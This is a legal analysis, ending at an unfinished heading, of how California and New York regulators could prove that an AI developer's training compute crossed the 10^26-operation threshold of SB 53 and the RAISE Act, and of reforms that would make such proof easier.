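No court has ruled on a compute estimate under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Courts in both states have often had to determine quantities that nobody measured properly, such as lost profits and unpaid tax, and the rules they developed for those cases would apply to training compute.

### Who has to prove what?

The burden is on the state to prove that the developer crossed the threshold. The California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 115* (1965) sets the standard at a preponderance of the evidence unless another law provides otherwise, and SB 53 sets no other standard for penalties. SB 53 does require "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, but only from an employer defending itself against a whistleblower's claim. A developer would therefore have trouble arguing that lawmakers meant the higher standard to cover penalties too.

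The developer might argue instead that a $1 million penalty is so severe that fairness requires stronger proof, but California precedent is against it. In *People v. Superior Court (Kaufman)* (1974), a false advertising case, the California Supreme Court called civil penalties a "severe punitive exaction" but still treated them as civil, so a defendant could not refuse to testify merely because the answers might lead to a penalty. The same court's *Weiner v. Fleischman* (1991) confirmed that even severe civil sanctions can be imposed on a preponderance of the evidence unless they threaten something like a parent's rights or a person's liberty. California *Financial Code section 5310* expressly applies that standard to Attorney General cases in which a continuing violation can bring penalties of $1 million a day, up to $5 million.

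New York uses the same standard by default in civil cases, and the RAISE Act's penalty section, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), does not change it. New York requires clear and convincing evidence for ordinary fraud, but the judge who ruled for ExxonMobil in 2019 required the Attorney General to prove the statutory fraud claims only by a preponderance of the evidence.

A penalty lawsuit is a poor candidate for shifting the burden of proof to the developer, even though the developer has all the records, because the Attorney General can subpoena them before suing and demand more in discovery. California courts do occasionally shift the burden. In *Wolf v. Superior Court* (2003), the novelist whose book was the basis for *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* claimed a share of Disney's revenue, and the Court of Appeal put the burden on Disney because it controlled the accounts. The same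 year, in *Sargent Fletcher v. Able*, another panel refused to shift the burden in a trade secrets case.

A milder and more useful rule is Section 412 of California's Evidence Code, under which courts should distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced something stronger. If a developer has complete scheduler logs but offers only an executive's rough estimate of 9 × 10^25 operations, the judge can hold that choice against the developer.

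The outcome may also depend on whether a judge or a jury decides the facts. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that a defendant has no right to a jury in an unfair competition case, even if the state seeks penalties. A developer sued under SB 53's penalty section might get a jury, because the state can recover only money under that section, which is traditionally a reason for allowing one. The developer would probably want a jury if its defense relied on doubt about the arithmetic.

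### Is a 74 percent chance enough?

Suppose the state's expert estimates that training a model took 1.3 × 10^26 operations. The inputs are uncertain, and the expert calculates that their combined error is a factor of 1.5 in either direction, at one standard deviation. This means there is about a two-thirds chance that the true total lies between 8.7 × 10^25 and 1.95 × 10^26.

Because the estimate comes from multiplying several inputs, its errors work as ratios, and the expert can treat the logarithm of the total as following a bell curve. The chance that the total exceeded 10^26 is then:

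*P = Φ(ln 1.3 ÷ ln 1.5) = Φ(0.65) ≈ 74%*

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. If the error factor is 2 instead of 1.5, the chance falls to about 65 percent. Epoch AI claims a 90 percent range of three times either way for its most reliable public estimates, which works out to a standard deviation, or error factor, of slightly under 2.

Both results are above 50 percent, which would meet the state's burden if probability alone decided it. But any central estimate above the threshold would pass that test, however poor the evidence. With an error factor of 10, the chance is still about 55 percent. Few judges would let the state win on the word of an expert who admitted to not knowing the total within a factor of ten.

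The calculation also leaves out everything the judge knew before hearing the expert's estimate. Suppose the evidence shows that similar companies' largest models typically took about 5 × 10^25 operations, give or take a factor of 2. Combining that with the expert's estimate of 1.3 × 10^26, which has an error factor of 1.5, lowers the chance that the developer crossed the threshold from 74 percent to about 52 percent. The developer's expert would make this point, and the two sides would then argue over which companies are similar.

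Courts have long been wary of deciding cases on probability alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a Massachusetts driver off the road at night. Only one company had a license to run buses on that street, but the state's highest court held that this was not enough to prove the bus was theirs. California's best-known example is *People v. Collins* (1968), a criminal case in which a prosecutor multiplied assumed probabilities to argue that a couple was almost certainly guilty. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction because nobody had proved the individual probabilities or shown that they were independent.

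A compute estimate can avoid these problems if its inputs come from the training run in dispute. If the developer's own logs record 75 million chip-hours, the estimate is about what this developer did. The estimate looks much more like the bus case if the expert infers compute from a benchmark score, based on how other companies' models performed.

### Two cases on estimates

California courts have both accepted and rejected estimates of quantities. In *Duran v. U.S. Bank*, 260 bank employees claimed unpaid overtime. According to Seyfarth's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*, the trial court accepted an expert's estimate that the employees averaged 11.87 overtime hours a week, with a 43 percent margin of error, and entered judgment for about $15 million. The Court of Appeal reversed, partly because the wide margin raised due process concerns. The California Supreme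 Court later upheld the reversal.

The same margin around 1.3 × 10^26 would give a range of 7.4 × 10^25 to 1.86 × 10^26, and a developer would cite *Duran*. The state could answer that the trial in *Duran* was also unfair because the court extrapolated from a small group of employees to everyone else, when the bank wanted to show that particular employees had no claim. A compute case has one defendant and one total, and the developer can contest every input.

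The state would prefer to cite *People v. Ashford University* (2024), in which the Attorney General accused an online university of misleading prospective students. The trial court used a sample to estimate 1,243,099 violations and imposed $22,375,782 in penalties, according to *Cal. appeals court affirms use of statistical sampling* (2024). The Court of Appeal approved the method and cut the penalties by less than $1 million because some violations were too old. But that estimate mostly determined how much the university would pay. In a compute case, an error in the estimate could make a developer liable for breaching a duty it never had.

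### How internal documents change the odds

A single candid company document may help the state more than a better formula would. Suppose investigators find a planning memo that budgets 1.4 × 10^26 operations for the model. If a company that crossed the threshold is four times as likely to have such a memo as one that did not, finding it raises the estimated probability of a crossing from 74 percent to about 92 percent, or from 65 percent to about 88 percent under the weaker estimate. Nobody can measure that factor of four precisely, and the expert should let the judge or jury decide how much the memo proves. Still, an estimate that looks marginal on its own can be persuasive when combined with other evidence.

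Prosecutors used documents this way in *People v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2017), a California Court of Appeal case. The online retailer had displayed inflated "list prices" beside its own prices to make its discounts look larger. The two sides called opposing experts on whether customers were misled, but the prosecutors also had a company email describing one list price as "egregiously overstated" and a 2008 internal study. In one of the study's samples, comparison prices averaged 15.3 percent above the highest price on any other website. Overstock had to pay $6,828,000.

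The developer's earlier answers can also help the attorney general. Regulatory Oversight's *California AG's Verdict in Consumer Protection Trial Upheld* (2025) observes that attorneys general often start with an advantage because defendants have already responded to their investigative demands. If a developer told investigators that reinforcement learning took 2 × 10^25 operations, it cannot easily claim half that at trial.

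Documents can also weaken the state's case. An engineer's calculation of 8.8 × 10^25, written before anyone mentioned an investigation, would be strong evidence for the developer. So would a decision to stop the run early, recorded at the time.

### Will the court admit the expert's evidence?

A judge can exclude an expert's estimate before anyone weighs it. California's main authority is the state Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*. Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, claimed that the university had ruined its prospects by mishandling a clinical study. Its expert calculated lost profits by comparing Sargon with the industry's leaders. He assumed the company would have become one of them, although it had about 0.5 percent of the world market. The trial judge excluded the testimony, an appeal court disagreed 2–1, and the Supreme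 Court upheld the trial judge.

Under *Sargon*, a judge should exclude an expert's opinion if it relies on material that an expert could not reasonably use, if that material doesn't support the expert's reasoning, or if the opinion is speculative. The court warned about figures that give a "delusive impression of exactness". It also told judges not to choose between competing experts, so if both sides use sound methods and reach different totals, the judge should admit both estimates.

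New York courts ask whether experts in the field generally accept the method. This test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 federal case about an early lie detector. They also require a proper foundation, meaning the expert must have applied the method to adequate facts. In *Parker v. Mobil Oil* (2006), a gas station worker blamed his leukemia on benzene in gasoline. The New York Court of Appeals accepted that an expert need not always measure exposure exactly and could use mathematical modeling. But it rejected the worker's experts because they had only called his exposure heavy, without estimating it by any accepted method.

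The parameter-and-token formula should pass both states' tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained it in a federal rule, the European Commission recommends it for some large models, and developers use it to plan their own runs. The formula based on chip time is also widely accepted. A developer would have a better chance of challenging the numbers the expert puts into either formula.

| Basis of the estimate | Developer's best objection | Would a court probably admit it? |
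|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens from the developer's records | The expert counted operations that the law excludes | Yes |
| Chip-hours and utilization from the developer's logs | The expert misunderstood how the company defined utilization | Yes |
| Chip-hours from invoices, utilization from other companies | Those companies' runs were too different | Yes, if the expert explains the comparison and gives a range |
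| Parameters guessed from price and speed, tokens guessed from similar models | Every important input is an assumption | Probably not |
| Benchmark scores alone | The method was not designed to find one model's compute | Probably not |

The third row resembles the comparison in *Sargon*. An expert who assumes 40 percent utilization has to show that the comparison runs used similar chips, number formats and cluster sizes. Otherwise, a court may find the gap between the invoices and the total too wide. The expert should also avoid reporting 1.0273 × 10^26 operations when the utilization figure is a rounded guess.

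The fourth row covers estimates like Vladimir Nesov's, which fell by about three-quarters when a few assumptions changed. A developer's lawyer would ask why the court should trust the new assumptions more than the old ones.

California also requires a new scientific technique to be generally accepted among experts, an older rule that *Sargon* left in place and that resembles New York's. The rule could exclude software designed to recognize a training run from its power use. New York's Court of Appeals applied that state's rule in *People v. Williams* (2020), which involved a program that New York City's medical examiner had developed for analyzing DNA mixtures. The court ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing on whether scientists outside the office accepted the program. If a state built its own tool for estimating training compute, it would likewise need independent researchers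 to test it.

California also limits experts' use of hearsay. Under *People v. Sanchez* (2016), an expert may explain general knowledge that comes from hearsay, such as how transformer models work, but may not present case-specific hearsay as true. A parameter count in a news article is case-specific hearsay, so the state would normally need the developer's own records to prove it.

### What if the training logs no longer exist?

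Developers generate enormous logs and delete many of them to save storage. SB 53 does little to stop this. Section 22757.12(f) requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years, and New York's RAISE Act has the same rule. Neither provision covers scheduler logs, token counts or checkpoints. A company that considers itself below the threshold and publishes no safety documents has made no redactions, so these provisions don't require it to keep anything.

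The duty to preserve training records therefore usually comes from the prospect of a lawsuit. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a dispute over erased school video, a California appeal court held that the duty begins when litigation is probable or likely, and that a remote possibility is not enough. New York courts ask whether the party reasonably anticipated litigation.

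A preservation letter or subpoena would normally be enough to trigger the duty to preserve evidence in either state. It is harder to establish that the duty began earlier. A note from a company's lawyer that its total is close to 10^26 probably does not make a lawsuit likely by itself. If the lawyer adds that a former engineer has threatened to go to the Attorney General, the company should stop deleting logs that day. The duty also covers automatic deletion. In *VOOM HD Holdings v. EchoStar* (2012), a New York appeal court upheld an adverse inference against a satellite company that had let its system keep purging emails after it should have expected a lawsuit.

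The two states differ on what the court may assume about the missing records:

- In California, section 413 of the Evidence Code lets a judge or jury draw an inference from a party's "willful suppression" of evidence. Ordinary carelessness is not enough.
- In New York, negligence can be enough. Under *Pegasus Aviation v. Varig* (2015), courts presume that records were relevant if a party destroyed them deliberately. If it was only negligent, the other side must show that they would have supported its case.

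Suppose surviving records show that a model's original training run took 9.2 × 10^25 operations. Invoices show that the company then used 8,000 H100s for 60 days, and a witness says at least some of that time went to reinforcement learning for the same model. At 25 percent utilization, the full 60 days would add about 1.03 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.02 × 10^26. The company says half of the time went to another model, but it deleted the logs a week after receiving a subpoena. A court could infer that the logs would have contradicted the company. If it did, the state would have good evidence that the model crossed the threshold.

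The inference is less useful if the state has no other evidence. It helps a court choose between two plausible accounts of the missing evidence, but it can't easily prove a total above 10^26 from an unexplained gap in the logs. It also doesn't apply if the company deleted the logs on its normal schedule two years before anyone expected a lawsuit.

Labor law has a stronger rule, but it probably does not apply here. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the US Supreme Court let workers whose employer had kept poor records prove their unpaid hours by reasonable inference, and then required the employer to disprove the estimate. Federal law had required the employer to record those hours, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to record its computing operations.

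### How long does the state have to sue?

Neither law sets its own deadline, so each state's general limitation periods apply.

| Claim | Usual time limit |
|---|---|
| SB 53 penalty | 1 year |
| California false advertising | 3 years |
| California Unfair Competition Law | 4 years |
| RAISE Act penalty | 3 years |
| New York Executive Law, section 63(12) | 6 years |

California's one-year limit comes from section 340(b) of its Code of Civil Procedure, which covers actions for a statutory "penalty to the people of this state". SB 53's penalty fits that description closely because only the Attorney General can recover it. Overstock tried to use the same section to limit the state's case under the Unfair Competition Law, but the California Court of Appeal refused because that law has its own four-year limit. The ruling is in an unpublished part of the opinion, which lawyers generally cannot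 cite as precedent, but a published case listed in Midpage's *People v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2017) supports the same result. In *State Air Resources Board v. Wilmshurst* (1999), a specific limitation period prevailed over the general one for penalties.

That reasoning helps the state only if the law sets a specific period, and SB 53 does not. After the year had passed, the state could still bring an unfair competition claim over a missing transparency report. But the maximum penalty for that one omission would fall from $1 million to $2,500, unless the court counted the violations differently.

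The state may have more time to sue when a developer breaches a recurring duty. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), a dispute over recurring copier charges, the California Supreme Court allowed each new charge to start its own limitation period. By the same reasoning, each quarterly risk summary that a developer failed to send could start a new one-year period.

Overstock also shows why a tolling agreement is useful. The retailer agreed to pause the limitations period on 24 March 2010. The prosecutors sued nearly eight months later, but the court still counted penalties back to 24 March 2006, the full four years before the pause.

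### New York's sales tax estimates

Tax collectors regularly have to prove a quantity that only the taxpayer recorded. Under section 1138 of New York's Tax Law, if a business files no sales tax return or an inaccurate one, the state can work out the tax from whatever information is available. If necessary, it can use "external indices" such as the business's purchases, stock, rent and number of employees. An auditor who knows how much beer a bar bought can estimate how much it sold, much as an investigator might estimate training compute from chip-hours.

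The method must be reasonably calculated to reflect the tax due. New York courts trace that test to *W. T. Grant Co. v. Joseph* (1957), in which a store chain lost its challenge to a New York City assessment. The estimate can be inexact if the taxpayer's poor records are the reason. Under *Surface Line Operators Fraternal Organization v. Tully* (1981), the taxpayer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that the method or the amount was wrong.

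Auditors can't use an estimate just because it is easier. In *Chartair v. State Tax Commission* (1978), an appeals court set aside an assessment because the auditors had extrapolated from a sample period without showing that the company's full records were inadequate. In a compute case, an attorney general should therefore ask for the logs first, record what is missing, and estimate only that part.

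The comparison with tax estimates fails on the burden of proof. New York's tax law expressly authorizes estimates, requires businesses to keep sales records and makes the taxpayer disprove the result. The RAISE Act does none of these things for compute. A compute estimate also decides whether the developer had any duties at all, while a tax estimate usually decides how much a business owes when no one disputes that it had to collect the tax. New York could cite the tax cases to show that its courts accept careful estimates, but not to make the developer prove that it was below the threshold.

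### The EPA's credible evidence rule

Many air pollution limits for factories came with an official test, such as sampling gas from a chimney, and companies once argued that no other evidence could prove a violation. If an inspector had not run the test on the day in question, the company might escape liability even when its own instruments showed excessive pollution. A federal court in California accepted a version of this argument in 1984.

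The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) answered in 1997 with its credible evidence rule, which allows the government to use any credible evidence relevant to whether a plant would have passed the official test. An engineer could use fuel records or continuous monitor readings to show that the plant would have failed. Industry groups challenged the rule, but in *Clean Air Implementation Project v. EPA* (1998) the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. dismissed the case as premature, so the rule remained in force.

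Some courts had already reached the same result without it. In 1995, a federal court in Colorado let the Sierra Club, an environmental group, use readings from a power company's own smoke monitors to prove violations at its Hayden plant. The company had argued that only observations by a trained person counted.

A state could cite these cases against a developer that insists on one way of calculating compute. SB 53 and the RAISE Act prescribe no official method, so the state needs no special rule to introduce logs, invoices and expert estimates together. But the lack of an official method also weakens the comparison with pollution cases, where the test that defines the limit is known and the other evidence only has to show what that test would have found. The parties in a compute case may disagree about what the correct method would count. Large polluters also commonly have to monitor their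 emissions and certify that they comply, which gives the government a record to start from.

### DTE Energy's projections

DTE Energy's dispute with the EPA concerned a forecast, so it is relevant to a developer that has begun a training run and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. In 2010, DTE renovated a unit at its coal-fired power plant in Monroe, Michigan. Federal rules required the company to forecast its emissions before such a renovation, and to get a permit if the renovation would cause a significant increase. For sulfur dioxide, that meant at least 40 tons a year.

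DTE projected that emissions would rise by thousands of tons. It attributed the whole increase to rising demand for electricity, which the rules let it exclude, and went ahead without the permit. The EPA sued, arguing that DTE had misused the exclusion. A district court ruled for DTE because the agency had not waited to see what happened to actual emissions.

The regional federal appeals court revived the case in 2013, holding that the EPA could challenge a company that had not followed the rules for making a projection. The district court then ruled for DTE again because emissions had not risen after the work. In 2017 the appeals court revived the case a second time, although the judges disagreed on the reasons. The US Supreme Court declined to hear it, and DTE settled in 2020, agreeing to pay a $1.8 million penalty and cut pollution at several plants.

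The case supports the view that a state can sue over a planned run before the final compute total is known. It also suggests that a developer can't defeat the claim just by finishing below its projection, at least for the period when it intended to cross the threshold.

However, the EPA's rules required DTE to make a projection and specified how, so the agency had something to check. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require no forecast. A state would have to find the intended total in the developer's training plan or budget, and could not treat a careless forecast as a violation. The DTE case also settled about ten years after the renovation, and a developer could train many generations of models in that time.

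### Can a developer argue that the law was unclear?

A developer close to the threshold may accept the state's arithmetic but dispute what the law counts. It could cite Pistillo and Villalobos, who found that existing compute thresholds left unclear how to treat reused and enlarged models. It could also point out that SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to look for simpler definitions that outsiders can verify, and argue that lawmakers would probably not have asked for this if the current definition were already easy to apply.

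The state would reply that Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before SB 53 and studied laws that lacked its counting rule. The instruction to the department is about future improvements, and a definition can have room for improvement without being too vague to enforce.

Due process also requires fair notice, so a court cannot punish a company that had no way to find out beforehand what the law required. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the agency's reading of its rules on toxic chemicals called PCBs but canceled a $25,000 fine because the company could not have known about that reading in advance. In a compute case, a court could likewise adopt the state's counting rule for the future but refuse to penalize the first developer to break it.

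How well this defense works depends on which operations take the total past the threshold. The table shows three hypothetical developers, each with a 400-billion-parameter model. Each row adds another category of operations to the running total.

| Operations included | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 8.6 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Plus training on reinforcement learning attempts | **1.10 × 10^26** | 9.6 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
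| Plus generating those attempts | 1.18 × 10^26 | **1.04 × 10^26** | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| Plus repeated calculations to save memory | 1.55 × 10^26 | 1.36 × 10^26 | **1.16 × 10^26** |

Developer A has almost no fair notice defense, because the statutes expressly include reinforcement learning. Developer B can argue that generating text is not training, but a careful lawyer would have warned it that a court might well disagree. Developer C has the best argument, because the European Commission tells developers to leave out repeated calculations and neither state has told developers to include them. The state's expert should prepare a table like this for the real model, so that the estimate is still useful if the state loses one legal argument.

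The parties would also disagree about how broadly to read a law that imposes penalties. Courts traditionally read such laws narrowly. But in *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), a case about lead in faucets, the California Supreme Court gave a broad reading to a civil law that protects the public, even though it carried penalties. SB 53 also includes an instruction to construe it liberally. The RAISE Act does not, so a developer's argument for a narrow reading may be stronger in New York.

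California courts have been unsympathetic to companies that complained only about the size of a penalty. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. Fremont Life* (2002), a case about annuity sales, an insurer argued that the Unfair Competition Law had not warned it that its conduct could bring a substantial penalty. The California Court of Appeal affirmed penalties of about $2.5 million. The US Supreme Court said in *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) that a company that deliberately goes very close to a legal line can fairly bear the risk of crossing it. A state would quote *Boyce* against a developer whose emails discuss stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 operations by its own count.

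### Does good faith help?

A developer that honestly miscounted has no general defense under either law. The good-faith exception covers only misleading statements, not a missing framework or transparency report. The result is similar under the Unfair Competition Law. In the Ashford case, the trial court's *Statement of Decision* includes the heading "No Good Faith Defense to Liability".

Good faith could still reduce the penalty. The amount depends on severity, and a developer that documented its method and underestimated its compute by 4 percent has a better case for leniency than one that told its engineers not to track the total. Judges sometimes set penalties far below the maximum. Regulatory Oversight reports that in the case against the retailer Curacao, which had sold credit insurance unlawfully, the court found 318,807 violations and awarded $25 for each, 1 percent of the $2,500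 allowed. The penalty still totaled $7,970,175.

A developer that failed to publish one framework and two transparency reports would have committed three violations, not hundreds of thousands. If a court imposed 1 percent of SB 53's maximum for each, the penalty would be $30,000. The state might still consider the case a success if it established that the company was a large frontier developer, because the company could not then call its next missing report an honest mistake.

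## Which rule changes would make the threshold easier to prove?

A compute case is hard to prove largely because the rules don't require a developer to keep training logs, file a compute total or explain why it considers itself below the threshold. Agencies in California and New York have some authority to change this, but most of the stronger measures would need a new statute.

### California's review of the definitions

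SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it must consider whether outsiders can verify a definition, and aim for one that is simple to apply and lets a company know whether it is covered before it trains or releases a model. The department must also align the definition with any federal one, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. It took public suggestions until 1 June 2026. The state's tracker of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed nothing filed as of August.

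Meeting all of these aims at once is hard. A test based only on revenue is simple and easy to check, but it would also cover supermarket chains. A developer knows its planned compute in advance, but outsiders can't see it.

The mandate is also limited to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department could recommend adding a spending test or clarifying whether repeated calculations count. Requiring developers to keep logs or undergo audits would go beyond the definitions, so legislators would probably have to take that up themselves.

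California legislators considered stronger tools in 2025 but dropped them to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, along with independent audits that would have begun in 2030. The regulation power would have let the state update the definition without a new bill, though the same office would then have both set the definition and enforced it. Losing the audits matters less for proving that a developer crossed the threshold, because a company that considered itself below it would have had no reason to hire an auditor.

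### What New York's regulator can already require

New York's DFS has more discretion. Its new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened a registration portal for large frontier developers on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's text, a disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office". DFS could therefore probably require each company to report the training compute of its largest model, which training stages that figure includes, and how the company calculated it. Companies must renew the statement after any material change to the reported information, so a much larger model could require a new filing.

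The figure might not stay confidential. The Act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from New York's Freedom of Information Law, but the exemption does not mention disclosure statements. A developer that wanted to keep its compute secret would have to rely on the general trade secret exemption.

DFS can also make rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements. It could use that power to state which operations count toward the threshold. A rule that counted repeated calculations, for example, would remove most of the fair notice defense for later training runs. As of early December 2026, DFS is not known to have proposed a rule on compute figures or training records.

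The main limit on this power is that the form goes only to companies that accept they are large frontier developers. If DFS required a filing from every company that might be one, a company below the threshold could argue that the Act doesn't apply to it. It would cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which the New York Court of Appeals struck down a public health council's smoking rules because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A rule that only spelled out how to count compute would be more likely to survive such a challenge.

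New York also needs staff to check the numbers. DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the Attorney General's ASSET unit was still hiring in November.

California would want any compute figures that DFS collected. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The Act expressly allows DIGIT to share incident reports and risk summaries with other government bodies. It doesn't expressly allow the same for disclosure statements, so DFS might need a rule or a separate agreement to share a compute total.

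### How the European Union handles it

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations or the company learns that it will. According to a recital, developers can know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold because they allocate computing power well in advance.

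The documentation rules would help a state attorney general more. Article 53 and Annex XI require developers of general-purpose models to record the compute and time used for training, and to give this information to the Commission on request. This duty begins far below the notification threshold, since the Commission treats 10^23 operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose. A developer that puts its total at 9 × 10^24, just under the notification threshold, must therefore still record that figure. Free and open-source models below the notification threshold are exempt.

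The Commission can also designate a model as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can consider the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users as well as its compute. The Commission could therefore apply the stricter rules to a model without proving that the model passed 10^25 operations. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

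These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Fines for missing a duty or supplying incorrect information can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $3 billion in revenue could be fined up to $90 million.

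The EU still depends on developers to count compute honestly, and a company that hides a large model won't notify anyone about it. But that company would have to falsify or omit a record that the law requires, and the Commission can penalize that without settling every dispute about the compute total. Designation would be harder to copy because it needs a regulator with technical staff and gives companies less advance certainty, which SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to improve.

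### What does Illinois add?

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law requires independent audits.

An auditor who examines a developer's safety practices may also see its compute records, and an attorney general could then subpoena the auditor's working papers. But if only covered companies have to hire auditors, the rule has the same gap as the audits California dropped. To close it, a state would also need to require companies below the threshold to have their compute calculations audited.

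New York Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill at the end of October under which state-licensed examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, similar to the Illinois audits (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*). Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, said outside researchers had only limited information and a few days to investigate the Hugging Face hack. An examiner checking compute would need better access than that, including to the scheduler logs.

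### Mandatory compute logs

The simplest reform is to require developers to keep the records needed to calculate compute: scheduler logs, token counts, training settings and a list of checkpoints. Current law requires almost none of this. A state could apply the requirement starting at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the main threshold, and make developers keep the records for five years.

The lower line matters because a state could enforce it with much rougher evidence. Suppose the only estimate of a model's compute is 10^26 operations, and it could be wrong by a factor of three either way. That estimate can't prove that the total exceeded 10^26. But the bottom of its range is about 3.3 × 10^25, so it is good evidence that the developer passed 10^25 and should have kept logs. The state can then penalize the developer if it has no logs. The legislature could also let courts accept a reasonable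 estimate in place of missing logs and require the developer to disprove it, much as the US Supreme Court did for workers' unpaid hours in *Mt. Clemens Pottery*.

Storing scheduler logs would cost very little. If a scheduler wrote one 100-byte line per chip per hour, a run of 70 million chip-hours would produce about 7 gigabytes. A single copy of a 400-billion-parameter model takes about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the rule should require a list of checkpoints rather than the checkpoints themselves. Most of the expense would be staff time, because engineers would have to label jobs consistently enough for an outsider to follow.

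Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and independent verification. Logs provide the records but not the verification. A dishonest developer could label part of a training run as serving customers, and an investigator might need the supplier's records to notice.

Critics can object that detailed logs would be valuable to thieves and competitors, and that the burden of keeping them would fall on companies the legislature chose not to regulate. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for choosing disclosure over rigid technical requirements. A retention rule can avoid some of this criticism by leaving the logs with the developer until the state has a reason to ask for them.

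### A signed statement of non-coverage

A state could require any company with more than $500 million in revenue that has trained a sizeable general-purpose model to file a short statement if it considers itself below the threshold. An executive would sign the statement under penalty of perjury. It would list the total compute used to train the company's largest model, the training stages included in that total, and the method used to calculate it.

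If developers had to file a compute figure and list the stages it covers, the state could sue over a false figure without proving that the model passed 10^26 operations. An accurate filing would also help, because it would show which stages the company had left out of its count.

DFS already does this in cybersecurity. Its regulation exempts small financial companies from some requirements, but a company that claims an exemption has to file a notice saying so. The US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a related rule for AI in September 2024. It would have required developers planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations to report each quarter, and developers that had reported before to confirm when they no longer had anything to report. The executive order behind the proposal was revoked four months later.

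Most companies would have to do only one calculation a year. Deciding who has to file is harder, because a bank that trained a small model to summarize documents shouldn't have to. A floor of 10^25 operations would exclude the bank, but the state would then have to prove that a company that filed nothing had passed the floor. Some companies might also challenge the filing as compelled speech, as xAI did with California's training data law. That argument is weaker against a confidential report to a regulator than against a duty to publish.

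### A presumption from chip-hours

A presumption lets a court treat one fact as established once a party proves another. A legislature could require courts to presume that a company with enough chip-hours crossed the threshold unless the company shows otherwise. The state could then begin its case with invoices, and the developer would have to explain how it divided up the computing.

The trigger could be the number of operations the chips could have performed in a year at their maximum 16-bit rate. A natural starting point is 2.5 × 10^26 possible operations, which at 40 percent utilization yields 10^26 actual operations. That equals about 70 million H100 chip-hours, but the statute would not need to name any particular chip.

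A company that used 120 million H100 chip-hours in a year at 40 percent utilization would have performed 1.7 × 10^26 operations, so the presumption would apply. If no model used more than half of those hours, the company could use a breakdown by project to show that none reached 10^26 operations that year. It would also have to account for any computing from earlier years that went into each model.

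How much the presumption helps depends on its strength. California's Evidence Code recognizes two kinds:

- One kind shifts only the burden of producing evidence, and disappears once the developer offers enough evidence to support a finding that it was below the threshold.
- The other shifts the burden of proof, so the developer loses if the court can't decide.

The weaker kind of presumption would be enough against a company that refuses to explain itself. The stronger kind would matter most when the logs are gone, but it is easier to challenge. In 1910 the US Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi law that presumed negligence when a train injured someone, because it found a rational connection between the injury and negligence. In 1929 it struck down a Georgia version whose presumption kept its force even after the railroad had produced evidence. Later decisions have been more lenient, and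 in 1976 the Court upheld several presumptions in favor of coal miners with black lung disease.

Critics would say a presumption punishes companies for buying computers. It would also cover almost every large AI company, including those that train many smaller models or mainly serve customers. The presumption is more useful against a mid-sized developer with few customers, because most of its computing plausibly went to one or two models.

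### Reporting by cloud providers

A law could require cloud companies to tell the state when a customer's use of AI chips passes a set level. The state could then add up a customer's reported use across several providers, and it would learn about little-known companies that might otherwise escape its attention. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar federal rule for foreign customers who train large AI models with American cloud companies.

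The federal Stored Communications Act generally stops public cloud providers from giving customers' records to a government in a civil matter, and California and New York can't override it. Congress could add an exception for this kind of report, but the states can't count on that.

Customer consent is a more practical route. A state could require each large frontier developer, and each company that files a statement of non-coverage, to authorize its providers to confirm its chip-hours. A company might argue that consent isn't real if the law compels it. If a court agreed, the state could still require the company itself to download and file the same records.

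Cloud providers would have to build a reporting system and risk offending large customers, and some customers might move to providers abroad. The rule would not cover companies that own their chips. Even with complete reports, an attorney general would mainly learn whom to question.

### Measurement by the chips

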